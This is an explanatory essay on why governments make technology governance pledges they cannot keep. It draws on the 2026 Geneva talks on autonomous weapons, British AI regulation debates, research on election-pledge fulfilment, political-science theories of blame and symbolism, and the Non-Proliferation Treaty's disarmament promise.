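# Why governments make unachievable technology governance pledges, and what follows from them

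## What makes a technology pledge unachievable, and what might follow from it

A technology pledge is a public statement by a party, a government or a company that it will do a specified thing about a technology or bring about a specified result. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, made one when he called for a binding international agreement by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2026, a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue talks until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) attributes this outcome to the rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the countries met. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Guterres had no vote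 there and little to offer the countries that objected.

A pledge is unachievable if its maker could not deliver it with the powers, time and partners available when making it. Governments and companies keep making such pledges, whether from hope, pressure or calculation, and the pledges can have consequences even when nobody keeps them.

### Four forms of pledge

| Form | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Who can check it |
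|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto or coalition promise | A party before an election, or several parties in a coalition treaty, the written programme they agree before governing together | No court. Voters can punish the party at the next election, and a coalition partner can threaten to leave | Opposition parties, journalists and researchers, from laws and budgets |
| Summit declaration | Governments that endorse a common text at an international meeting | Nobody, since the text has no legal force | Anyone who compares the text with what each government later does |
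| Voluntary commitment | Companies, usually after a government has brokered the terms | Nobody directly, since a breach carries no legal penalty. The government can threaten legislation | Mostly the companies themselves, which hold the evidence |
| Target set by an international body | The body's head or its assembly | Nobody. Member states decide whether to act | Anyone, once the date has passed |

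The four forms, including election promises, have almost no formal enforcement. They differ more in how easily outsiders can tell whether a pledge was kept. Anyone can check whether a treaty exists by the end of 2026, but checking whether a company tested an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it requires access to the company's records. A coalition treaty is one of the stronger forms, because the partner that secured the written promise can also use its cabinet seats to complain.

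Within each form, some pledges promise an action, such as introducing a bill, and others promise an outcome, such as a world without nuclear weapons. Governments usually control their actions, but they control far fewer outcomes. Many arguments about broken promises arise because one side reads a pledge as a promise to act and the other reads it as a promise of an outcome.

### Why a maker cannot deliver

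Sometimes a pledge cannot be met without the consent of states that refuse to give it. At Geneva, most participating governments held that existing law did not fit automated targeting. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered the technology. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference settled on "elaborate" instead.

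A pledge can also fail because nobody has defined what it promises. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Control might mean that a person approves each action the system takes, that a person can switch it off, or only that its developer can retrain it. Until governments choose among these, nobody can show whether a government has kept the principle. Vagueness of this sort is common outside AI too, and *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization* (Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson, 2024) treats ambiguity as a widespread feature of contemporary politics.

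Other pledges are unachievable because governments or leaders lack time or capacity. Guterres's deadline falls at the end of 2026, when he leaves office. The capacity to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) includes access to models that foreign companies own. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, gets early access to American ones. Officials fear the institute could lose that access if Britain created a new regulator, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Without it, the government would struggle to keep a promise to test models, however many inspectors it hired.

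Finally, a pledge can be unachievable because it contradicts another commitment by the same government. Outside technology, the best-known British case is a prime minister's promise to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) attributes the continued high numbers to European Union rules on free movement, domestic demand for migrant labour, and global shocks. Britain was then an EU member, bound by treaty to admit workers from other member states, so ministers could not fully control the number they had promised to cut. A government that promises both to ban a type of weapon and to match its allies' equipment runs the same risk.

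### Unachievable or dropped

A pledge that its maker could have kept but chose to abandon deserves a different judgement from an unachievable one, but people disagree about which kind they are looking at. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried. Constantin reported that Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, disagrees and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

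Reynolds and Byrne are partly talking about different pledges. Reynolds also said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He was talking about an outcome, and he is surely right that no British statute can make American or Chinese models safe. Byrne is defending an action, a law on what companies may sell in one country. The government gave Byrne's position some support in October 2026, when it tabled a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

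*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that by early December ministers wanted international agreement on safeguards before any dedicated domestic law, and hoped to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it. Keeping the pledge had required only Parliament, but now it also depended on other governments. Since the test is based on the powers available when the party made the pledge, the law still counts as achievable, and Reynolds described a drawback of passing it. That drawback may be real, because if developers withheld their newest models, the law would govern companies that no longer offered those models in Britain.

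Ministers have an incentive to call a dropped pledge impossible. In experiments in Finland and Germany, people judging invented cases of unkept pledges were more forgiving when the coalition had put obstacles in the party's way (Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues, 2025, *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments*).

### How often parties keep ordinary election pledges

Parties in office keep more of their promises than the public expects. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards, and found that parties in office had at least partly kept a clear majority of theirs. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

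An earlier manuscript of the article, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and gives the method and the rates in detail. A statement counted as a pledge only if it committed the party to one specific action or outcome and researchers could later establish whether it had happened, so "We support fair treatment for all" did not count. Nine researchers separately marked up part of one Canadian manifesto, and pairs of them agreed, on average, on about 74 per cent of the statements that at least one person had marked as a pledge. Agreement was higher, at 93 per cent, on whether a party had kept a given pledge.

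Governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 per cent. In Britain, where every government in the sample was a single party with a parliamentary majority, the figure was 86 per cent. Within Sweden, it was 87 per cent under single-party minority governments and 68 per cent under a majority coalition. Across the whole sample, coalition parties' odds of keeping a pledge were at most about a third of those of parties governing alone with a majority.

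The Swedish figures suggest that sharing the cabinet hinders a party's programme more than lacking a parliamentary majority does. A coalition partner can hold back a measure it never wanted. A party is more likely to keep a pledge if it holds the prime minister's office or if a partner made a similar promise. Holding the ministry responsible for the subject made no detectable difference, which is a little surprising. Short governments can still get a lot done. A Canadian minority government that lasted just over a year at least partly kept 72 per cent of its pledges.

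Newer work has not overturned the general picture. Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept?*, put the rate at 61 per cent for 7,770 pledges by governing parties in the same 12 countries, from the 1970s to the 2010s. In their model, the probability that a party keeps a pledge falls from 0.81 in a country with little exposure to the world economy to 0.50 in one with a lot, though parties in exposed countries did not promise less.

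These rates are a poor guide to pledges that depend on foreign governments. A coalition partner has signed a joint programme and may lose office if the government falls, whereas a foreign government has signed nothing and risks nothing by refusing. A coalition also has perhaps two or three parties to satisfy, while a consensus body can have more than a hundred members. If each of 128 states were 99 per cent likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 per cent (0.99^128). Real states do not decide independently, but the true odds may well be worse because some of the states most likely to refuse are the ones building the weapons.

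The counting rules also limit how far the 59 per cent figure applies here. The sample excludes vague statements, and so leaves out pledges whose object nobody has defined. "At least partly" is also a generous standard for a treaty. A tax cut half the promised size still leaves people with more money, but an arms ban without the main producers may change very little on a battlefield.

The limited evidence suggests that governments keep a smaller share of their pledges when they depend on others. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* found this for parties in Quebec compared with Canada's federal parties, partly because the province shares powers and money with the federal government. Ottawa and Quebec at least belong to one state with common courts, which parties to an international treaty usually do not. The evidence on economic exposure is only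 suggestive, because Schneider and Thomson found a clearer effect for flows of trade and money than for legal commitments, which more closely resemble a treaty on weapons or AI.

### What can follow, and how to recognise it

An unkept pledge can still make an issue a higher priority for governments to discuss, fund and negotiate. Evidence of this agenda effect would be meetings, budget lines or negotiating mandates whose authors refer back to the pledge. The Geneva decision to draft a text in 2027 and 2028 would qualify if there were evidence that the negotiators acted because of the 2026 date, but the date alone does not show that they did.

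An accountability hook is wording that parliaments, campaigners, courts or journalists can later cite to demand action or an explanation. It can be identified when someone quotes the pledge and an official has to answer. After Geneva, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. His deadline made the shortfall easy to point out.

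The cynicism effect is a loss of trust that makes later rules harder to pass or less credible. The sign of it is a drop in trust, after a pledge fails, among people who knew of the pledge. Low trust alone is not a sign, because people in most countries already doubt politicians' promises, including the many that politicians keep.

A pledge pre-empts binding rules when people hear it, assume that someone is handling the problem, and press less for those rules. The clearest signs are ministers or companies citing a pledge as a reason to vote down a bill, and weaker support for a law among people who have heard of the pledge. Britain's decision to wait for an international agreement could have this effect, although Business Quarter described continuing pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

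A pledge may also have no effect. Nobody cites it, and spending, law and opinion continue as they would have without it. This outcome is easy to overlook because a forgotten pledge leaves little to study. The other effects can occur together, so campaigners may be quoting a promise just as voters stop believing it.

### What would have happened without the pledge

The effect of a pledge is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. The counterfactual problem is that we can observe only the first. Simply counting the pledges that came true can therefore mislead, as election pledges show. Thomson and colleagues found that 89 per cent of governing parties' 755 pledges to leave something as it was came true at least in part, but many of those things would presumably have stayed the same anyway. In Germany, 45 per cent of the pledges made by parties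 that ended up in opposition also came true at least in part, although those parties held no executive office. Sometimes governing parties had promised the same thing, any government would have passed the measure, or ministers borrowed a popular idea.

The same caution applies to pledges that fail. States had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than ten years before the Geneva conference, so two more years of talks are roughly what an observer would have predicted without a deadline. A frightening incident may also prompt both a minister to make a pledge and parliament to pass a law, which makes the law look like a result of the pledge. Conversely, leaders tend to make unachievable pledges about the hardest problems, so a comparison with easier issues makes the pledges look useless.

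Researchers can partly separate a pledge's effects from those of other causes. They can compare states that made a pledge with similar states that did not, though the states that pledged were often keener to begin with. They can check whether a trend changed at the date of the pledge, or read minutes and speeches to see whether officials gave the pledge as their reason, but officials may say so for show. They can also run experiments that tell only a randomly chosen group of participants about a pledge. Random choice rules out common causes, but these experiments measure how people answer a survey shortly after reading about a promise, and a real pledge may take years to fail.

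## Why governments promise what they cannot deliver

A government that makes a public promise risks some of its reputation, so promising only what it can do would seem safer. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) explains part of this risk by modelling an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can at any time start a war, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down faces audience costs, the political damage from retreating in front of a watching public, and these costs grow the longer the standoff lasts. Letting them grow is evidence that a leader is not bluffing, because a bluffing leader would be less willing to do so.

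If technology pledges worked the same way, governments would rarely make one they expected to break. But in a crisis the public can usually see who backed down and when, whereas a pledge to secure a treaty may expire years later, under a different minister, after a foreign government has refused to sign. Scholars dispute how often audience costs arise even in crises. An explanation of unachievable pledges therefore has to identify either a gain that outweighs the cost or a reason the government expects to escape it.

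### Pleasing and reassuring an audience

Sometimes the audience wants only the statement. Mayhew's *Congress* (1974) divides the activities that help American legislators win re-election into advertising, credit claiming and position taking. Advertising spreads a member's name, and credit claiming persuades people that the member personally got the government to do something they wanted. Position taking means publicly stating a judgement on something that politically active people care about. Mayhew wrote that "the position itself is the political commodity", so the member has to say pleasing things but need not make them happen.

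Members of Congress rely on taking positions because credit for large achievements is hard to claim. A member can plausibly claim credit for a dam in the home district, but hardly anyone believes that one legislator out of 535 curbed inflation, and voters can't easily check. Mayhew expected members to make emphatic declarations where their constituents agreed and to waffle where constituents were divided. Senator James Vardaman of Mississippi campaigned for years to repeal the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Repeal would have needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

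In a consensus body, a minister from one of 128 member states can blame the others for inaction, much as Mayhew's legislator can blame hundreds of colleagues. A government with a parliamentary majority cannot normally do this at home. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper on the American Congress, found that people believe legislators' claims of credit and respond well to them, but that few of these claims reach the public. If the same is true of pledges, few voters hear them, and the audience that matters may be mostly campaigners, journalists and party members. Mayhew's explanation would fit badly if a government made its pledge quietly, or kept assigning staff and money to it long after that audience had lost interest.

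Murray Edelman, another American political scientist, was more interested in frightened audiences. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished people's interest in resources from their interest in symbols suggesting that someone is suppressing a threat. A group may fall quiet because it has received the symbol, even if it has received nothing else. In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), he wrote that this happens when an issue is too complex for people to judge the results and many of them are anxious about it. He gave the example of the commissions that supervise American gas and electricity prices. Economists had concluded that these commissions typically did little to keep rates low, yet few customers protested when a commission approved an increase.

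Powerful AI and autonomous weapons seem to meet both conditions. Edelman thought officials could reassure the public without lying, and that those who believe in a symbol spread it most effectively. The theory is therefore hard to test by asking whether a minister was sincere, and easier to test by looking at a pledge's timing and the public response. A pledge made after a public scare fits the theory better than one made in a calm year. *Symbolic Policy*, a study of European responses to Covid-19 and French responses to the 2015 terrorist attacks, also found that timing affects how leaders use symbols. If public alarm rises after a pledge, the pledge did not reassure people, though the minister may still have hoped it would.

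### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions rather than win praise, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The strategies he listed include passing the buck and "jumping on the bandwagon". A minister who signs a popular declaration joins the bandwagon and does not have to explain a refusal. A minister who promises to seek an international agreement passes the buck to a body where responsibility for failure is hard to assign.

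People can also blame a politician for breaking a promise, so Weaver's argument explains an unachievable pledge only if refusing to make it would bring more blame, or bring it sooner, than failing to keep it. The argument would explain a pledge poorly if other governments had declined to sign it and nobody had criticised them.

Politicians may also overestimate the danger of blame. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, reported that voters do not seem to punish governments systematically for cutting welfare, although researchers had long treated such cuts as electorally risky. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that leaders did better in a crisis by accepting responsibility than by deflecting it. Fear of blame could still be a motive, since people often act on exaggerated fears. *From Claiming Credit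 to Avoiding Blame* combines this motive with the desire for credit in a single theory and applies it to American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s.

### Bargaining at two tables

A head of government who negotiates abroad also has to satisfy parties, legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. Each country's win-set is the set of international agreements that its domestic constituents would approve. Governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their countries' win-sets overlap, and the smaller the win-sets, the greater the risk that a leader will promise something that people at home then reject.

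Putnam called such a failure involuntary defection, as opposed to voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but chooses not to. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Putnam warned that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart, partly because a negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. A minister may do the same by calling a dropped pledge impossible.

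This sort of failure depends on uncertainty. Putnam noted that negotiators who knew every win-set exactly would never submit an agreement that was bound to fail. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the leaders took unusual care over what each could deliver. Jimmy Carter promised to decontrol American oil prices by the end of 1980, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, and the Japanese prime minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments carried out almost the whole package. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the measure and could use foreign pressure to overcome its opponents.

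A leader may make an ambitious promise abroad to win an argument at home, and the promise fails if opponents at home hold out. Leaders can also gain from a summit without any such plan. Putnam thought later Western summits had put publicity above substance, so that leaders could enjoy the domestic benefits of appearing on the world stage without the trouble of reaching a real agreement. His theory explains less when all the important groups at home support a pledge and only foreign governments stand in the way, though domestic enthusiasm might still explain why the leader made it.

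#### Coalition partners

Putnam's model includes the leaders of coalition parties as negotiators, since each needs a text that the party's own members will accept. Suppose one party wants to ban a type of weapon and its partner does not. The first party could demand a national law or a cut in the defence budget, but either would require an immediate concession from the partner. A commitment to work towards a worldwide ban is a much smaller concession, particularly if the partner expects other states to refuse, and it still gives the first party something to show its members. On this explanation, the partner signs because the goal is out of reach, and it might have rejected an achievable version.

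Vague wording and distant dates make the concession even easier to make. But coalition bargaining doesn't explain a pledge that every party in the coalition had already made in its own manifesto, and the explanation looks weak if parties governing alone make such pledges just as often.

#### Asking for too much on purpose

Some governments may not expect to get what they promise. Putnam adopted the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a negotiator gains power from being visibly unable to concede. For example, suppose the strictness of a weapons treaty is scored from 0 to 100. If states that want a ban would accept anything above 30, and the producers of the weapon would accept anything below 50, a deal is possible between 30 and 50. The states that want a ban then publicly pledge to secure a total one. If this makes their leaders too embarrassed to accept anything below 45, the possible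 deals lie between 45 and 50, which suits them. If they could not accept anything below 60, no deal is possible.

Schelling warned of this kind of stalemate. Putnam added that rallying supporters behind a demand can change their attitudes irreversibly and make a later compromise harder to approve. Leaders who were asking for more than they expected to get would likely have a fallback ready and accept a reasonable compromise. If they turn down good offers and have no fallback, they probably meant what they said.

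### Organised hypocrisy and honest mistakes

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson (1986) argued that an organisation facing conflicting demands, as governments do, can satisfy one group with talk, another with formal decisions and a third with what it actually produces. He drew on studies of Swedish municipalities, including a city where voters wanted many large building projects but there was money for only one. Before an election, the leading politicians listed 44 projects with a school at the top, and in the campaign they said they would build the school as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. The school was missing from the following year's budget, and the only project the city carried out that year was a new town hall.

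In Brunsson's view, this does not require any individual to be a hypocrite, because different people may do the talking, the deciding and the building. He also suggested that talk in one direction can make it easier to act in the other. Socialist governments, he thought, often find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages to fight inflation. By the same reasoning, a defence ministry might find it easier to buy more autonomous systems if the foreign ministry is calling for a ban. Brunsson considered problems without solutions especially useful, since nobody can insist that the organisation solve them, and it can keep discussing them indefinitely.

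The city's behaviour has simpler explanations, though. The politicians may have wanted the school and then lost the argument about money. Brunsson inferred from the overall pattern that the inconsistency was useful. If spending and procurement move toward a pledge, however slowly, his explanation probably does not apply.

Bad forecasting could produce the same gap between promises and results. Putnam reported that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries, even though they were experienced and had met repeatedly. He also cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that in international crises the few decision makers who tried to assess an opponent's internal politics did "pretty miserably". A minister who expects a reluctant government to change its mind may be making a similar mistake.

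Brunsson offers a reason why such optimism survives. He argued that organisations that have to act do better when they consider only one or two options and concentrate on the good consequences, because a full and realistic assessment creates doubt. A campaign for a treaty may need some of this enthusiasm to get started. It is hard to believe that a minister was sincerely over-optimistic if there is evidence that they read a written warning from officials that the goal was impossible.

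### Why signed treaties are mostly modest

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, which seems to contradict the argument above, but this may show only that they choose easy commitments. In the 1990s a group of scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that states generally comply with little enforcement, and that most breaches come from ambiguous texts, weak capacity or social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it showed. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras in one district have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes in concerts than those in another, and who concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music, and states can likewise choose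 treaties that are easy to keep.

Downs and his co-authors defined the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their trade model shows why depth is hard to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent can survive if each country knows that cheating would bring two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

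Several well-known treaties look shallow by this measure. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed their total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members violated it repeatedly. Japan's battleship Yamato was 95 per cent heavier than announced. Exceptions include the later treaties that cut nuclear missiles and conventional forces in Europe with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledged these but doubted their depth, because the collapse of the Soviet system had already changed what its government would have done without the treaties.

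A state that signs a binding treaty has some reason to fear detection and retaliation if it breaks the treaty, so it avoids obligations it cannot meet. A government that issues a pledge without legal force has much less to fear and can promise whatever its audience would like. Treaties therefore tend to be modest and well kept, while pledges can be ambitious and poorly kept.

If this argument is right, when somebody proposes adding inspections and penalties to an ambitious pledge, governments that made it because breaking it would have few consequences should ask for weaker wording. A government that accepts the penalties and keeps the wording was probably serious about the pledge.

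### A small decision model

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. A government is considering a promise that it knows it will break. It makes the promise when

V > d × q × C

where V is the gain now, d is the chance that it will still be in office when the promise fails, q is the chance that people will then blame it, and C is the cost of that blame.

| | Domestic promise | Promise that a foreign veto will defeat |
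|---|---|---|
| Gain now (V) | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of still being in office (d) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of being blamed (q) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost of blame (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost (d × q × C) | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Gain minus expected cost | −2.8 | +0.8 |

The domestic promise is worth making only if the government can keep it, but the promise that depends on foreign states is worth making even though it will fail, because most people will blame the veto. With these values for V, d and C, an empty promise is worth making whenever q is below one third. Ministers can lower q by choosing vague words or by signing jointly with many others, and they can lower d by setting a distant date. If d were only 0.2, the expected loss from the domestic promise would be 1.6, and even an empty domestic promise would be worth making. Leaders near the end of their time in office should therefore be more tempted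 to make such promises.

The model assumes that the government knows it will fail. If ministers instead put the chance of failure at 30 per cent, the expected penalty for the domestic promise falls from 4.8 to 1.44. That is less than the benefit of 2, so an honest but over-optimistic government makes the promise. The model also assumes that a government loses nothing by staying silent. If refusing to promise would bring blame of 3, as Weaver's argument suggests it might, the domestic promise becomes just worth making, because the benefit of 2 plus the avoided blame of 3 is more than the penalty of 4.8.

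V and C are also linked in practice. A more prominent announcement wins more approval, but by Fearon's reasoning it should also raise the political penalty for backing down. After several foreign vetoes, voters may start to blame the minister who keeps promising to overcome them. A coalition has no single decision maker, so one partner may gain V while both share the blame. Parties also outlast their ministers, so the damage from a broken promise does not end when a leader retires. Finally, some ministers care about the cause and may think a failed pledge worthwhile if it gets negotiations started, a benefit the model leaves out.

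Nobody can measure V or C well enough to use this formula to predict a particular decision. The formula is more useful for comparing situations, such as a promise that parliament can fulfil alone and one that needs a hundred foreign signatures.

### What each explanation should leave behind

In a real case, the explanations should leave different evidence in drafts, budgets, votes and the wording of the pledge.

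| Explanation | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|
| Position taking | Wording close to what campaigners or party members had asked for. Heavy publicity on the day, but no new staff or budget line |
| Symbolic reassurance | A pledge soon after a public scare, in the language of safety and control. Later speeches that cite it as proof that the matter is in hand |
| Coalition bargaining | The goal in one partner's manifesto but not the other's. Verbs that weaken between drafts, for example from "ban" to "work towards a ban" |
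| Blame avoidance | A late signature, after most comparable governments had signed. Internal papers about how a refusal would look |
| Two-level game | A summit promise on a measure already stuck at home. A lost or postponed vote on ratification |
| Organised hypocrisy | Spending or procurement that runs against the pledge. Ministries that describe the policy differently at the same time |
| Sincere over-optimism | Early budgets, staff and interim deadlines. Confident internal forecasts, and new plans once these prove wrong |
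| Deliberate over-asking | A fallback text that predates the public demand. A vote for a weaker compromise |

Some of this evidence fits more than one explanation. A pledge may lack a budget line because it was position taking, or because a coalition partner that never wanted it blocked the money. Early drafts would help to separate the two, but governments often keep them secret for decades. For recent pledges, researchers have to rely more on published wording, budgets, votes and what participants tell journalists. Participants may also give different accounts because they had different reasons. One party may have believed in the goal while its partner accepted the pledge because it expected the goal to fail.

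## Nuclear disarmament, a promise made in 1968

The best-known promise to get rid of a technology is Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its effects are much easier to trace than those of AI pledges, which are only a few years old, because governments, judges and campaigners have argued over it for more than half a century. Unlike a manifesto or a summit declaration, Article VI is binding international law. This makes less practical difference than it might seem, because the article sets no deadline and the International Court of Justice can rule on a complaint only if the accused government has accepted its jurisdiction.

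### What the nuclear states promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available in full from UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may not help others get the bomb. Every other party gives up the right to acquire one and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check that its civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In return, the non-nuclear states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise in Article VI.

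Article VI is a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The negotiations must also cover "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control", which would include conventional forces. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, and the article gives no timing for disarmament.

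The vagueness of Article VI was deliberate. *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007), written while Ford was an American official responsible for non-proliferation, traces its drafting. In the mid-1960s India, the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) and others wanted to tie the treaty to cuts in existing arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, arguing that linking the two would endanger both, and Washington suggested periodic reviews instead. Mexico then proposed a duty to negotiate in good faith towards specific measures. The superpowers' draft of January 1968 kept Mexico's good-faith wording but dropped the specific measures.

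The negotiation of the disarmament pledge resembles the coalition bargaining described in the previous section, with verbs that weaken from one draft to the next. The superpowers wanted signatures from countries that might otherwise build a bomb, and those countries needed to show they had gained something by agreeing not to.

Whether the pledge was unachievable depends on which promise is meant. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could have negotiated, and any could have dismantled its own weapons, as South Africa did around 1990. None could rid the world of nuclear weapons by itself, still less bring about general disarmament.

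### Three renewals

The drafters gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it. States without nuclear weapons therefore had some leverage at the 1995 conference. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and in the same package the nuclear states accepted a short programme on disarmament. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces this programme and its two successors. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including "an unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament.

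| Year | Commitment | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear test explosions by 1996 | Negotiators met the deadline, but too few of the required states have ratified the ban for it to take effect |
| 1995 | Begin talks at once on a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in warheads) | No treaty and no sustained negotiations |
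| 2000 | Totally eliminate the five arsenals | All five states still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them |
| 2000 | Bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |
| 2010 | Bring New START, an American-Russian treaty limiting long-range weapons, into force | It took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026 without a successor |
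| 2010 | Ratify the test ban "with all expediency" | The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |

Governments did best with specific tasks they could finish soon. The commitment to eliminate all arsenals has no deadline, so no government has ever formally been overdue.

When the non-nuclear states agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they also gave up their main means of pressure, the threat to let it lapse or to renew it only for a fixed period. They can still complain at a review conference every five years, but they cannot strengthen Article VI on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

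### Far fewer warheads, but no longer falling stockpiles

The nuclear states had roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature. The number peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimated that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths from the peak. Researchers who score election pledges would probably count the promise as partly kept.

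The total makes progress look better than it is, though, because it includes about 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Military stockpiles, which hold the weapons available for use, contained 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes these estimates, the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old weapons. The institute expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled.

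Article VI deserves little credit for the earlier cuts. Arsenals grew for the first sixteen years after the treaty took effect. They shrank only from the late 1980s, when Washington and Moscow, which had been negotiating limits since the early 1970s, began to eliminate weapons. The Cold War was ending by then, and both governments had their own reasons to spend less. American officials later cited those cuts as evidence of compliance with Article VI, but this does not show that the United States would have kept the weapons without it. The number of nuclear-armed states has meanwhile risen from five to nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

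### What the judges said, and declined to say

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, answered a question from the General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split on the answer, but they agreed unanimously that states must negotiate towards nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. They read Article VI as a duty to achieve "a precise result" as well as a duty to try.

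The nuclear states reply that Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith, but not to reach an agreement. Ford's article gives the fullest version of this argument. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, and nobody had asked the Court what Article VI meant. The drafters wrote clear commands elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have required states to conclude negotiations if they had wanted to. A government can also negotiate in good faith and fail because another government will not agree. Ford quotes the American negotiator Gerard Smith, who said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

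Ford seems to have the better case on the wording and the drafting history. The strongest evidence against him comes from later promises, since the parties to a treaty can settle its meaning by a later agreement. The final document of 2010 refers to "legally binding commitments by the nuclear-weapon States to nuclear disarmament". Ford accepted that the 2000 conference could have settled the treaty's meaning in this way but denied that it had. A commentary on his website, New Paradigms Forum, objected that the 2010 text was an attempt to create retroactively the obligations that states had defeated in the 1960s.

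Even on Ford's reading, the nuclear states have a duty to try. A government that has stopped trying therefore has a much weaker excuse than one that tried and failed.

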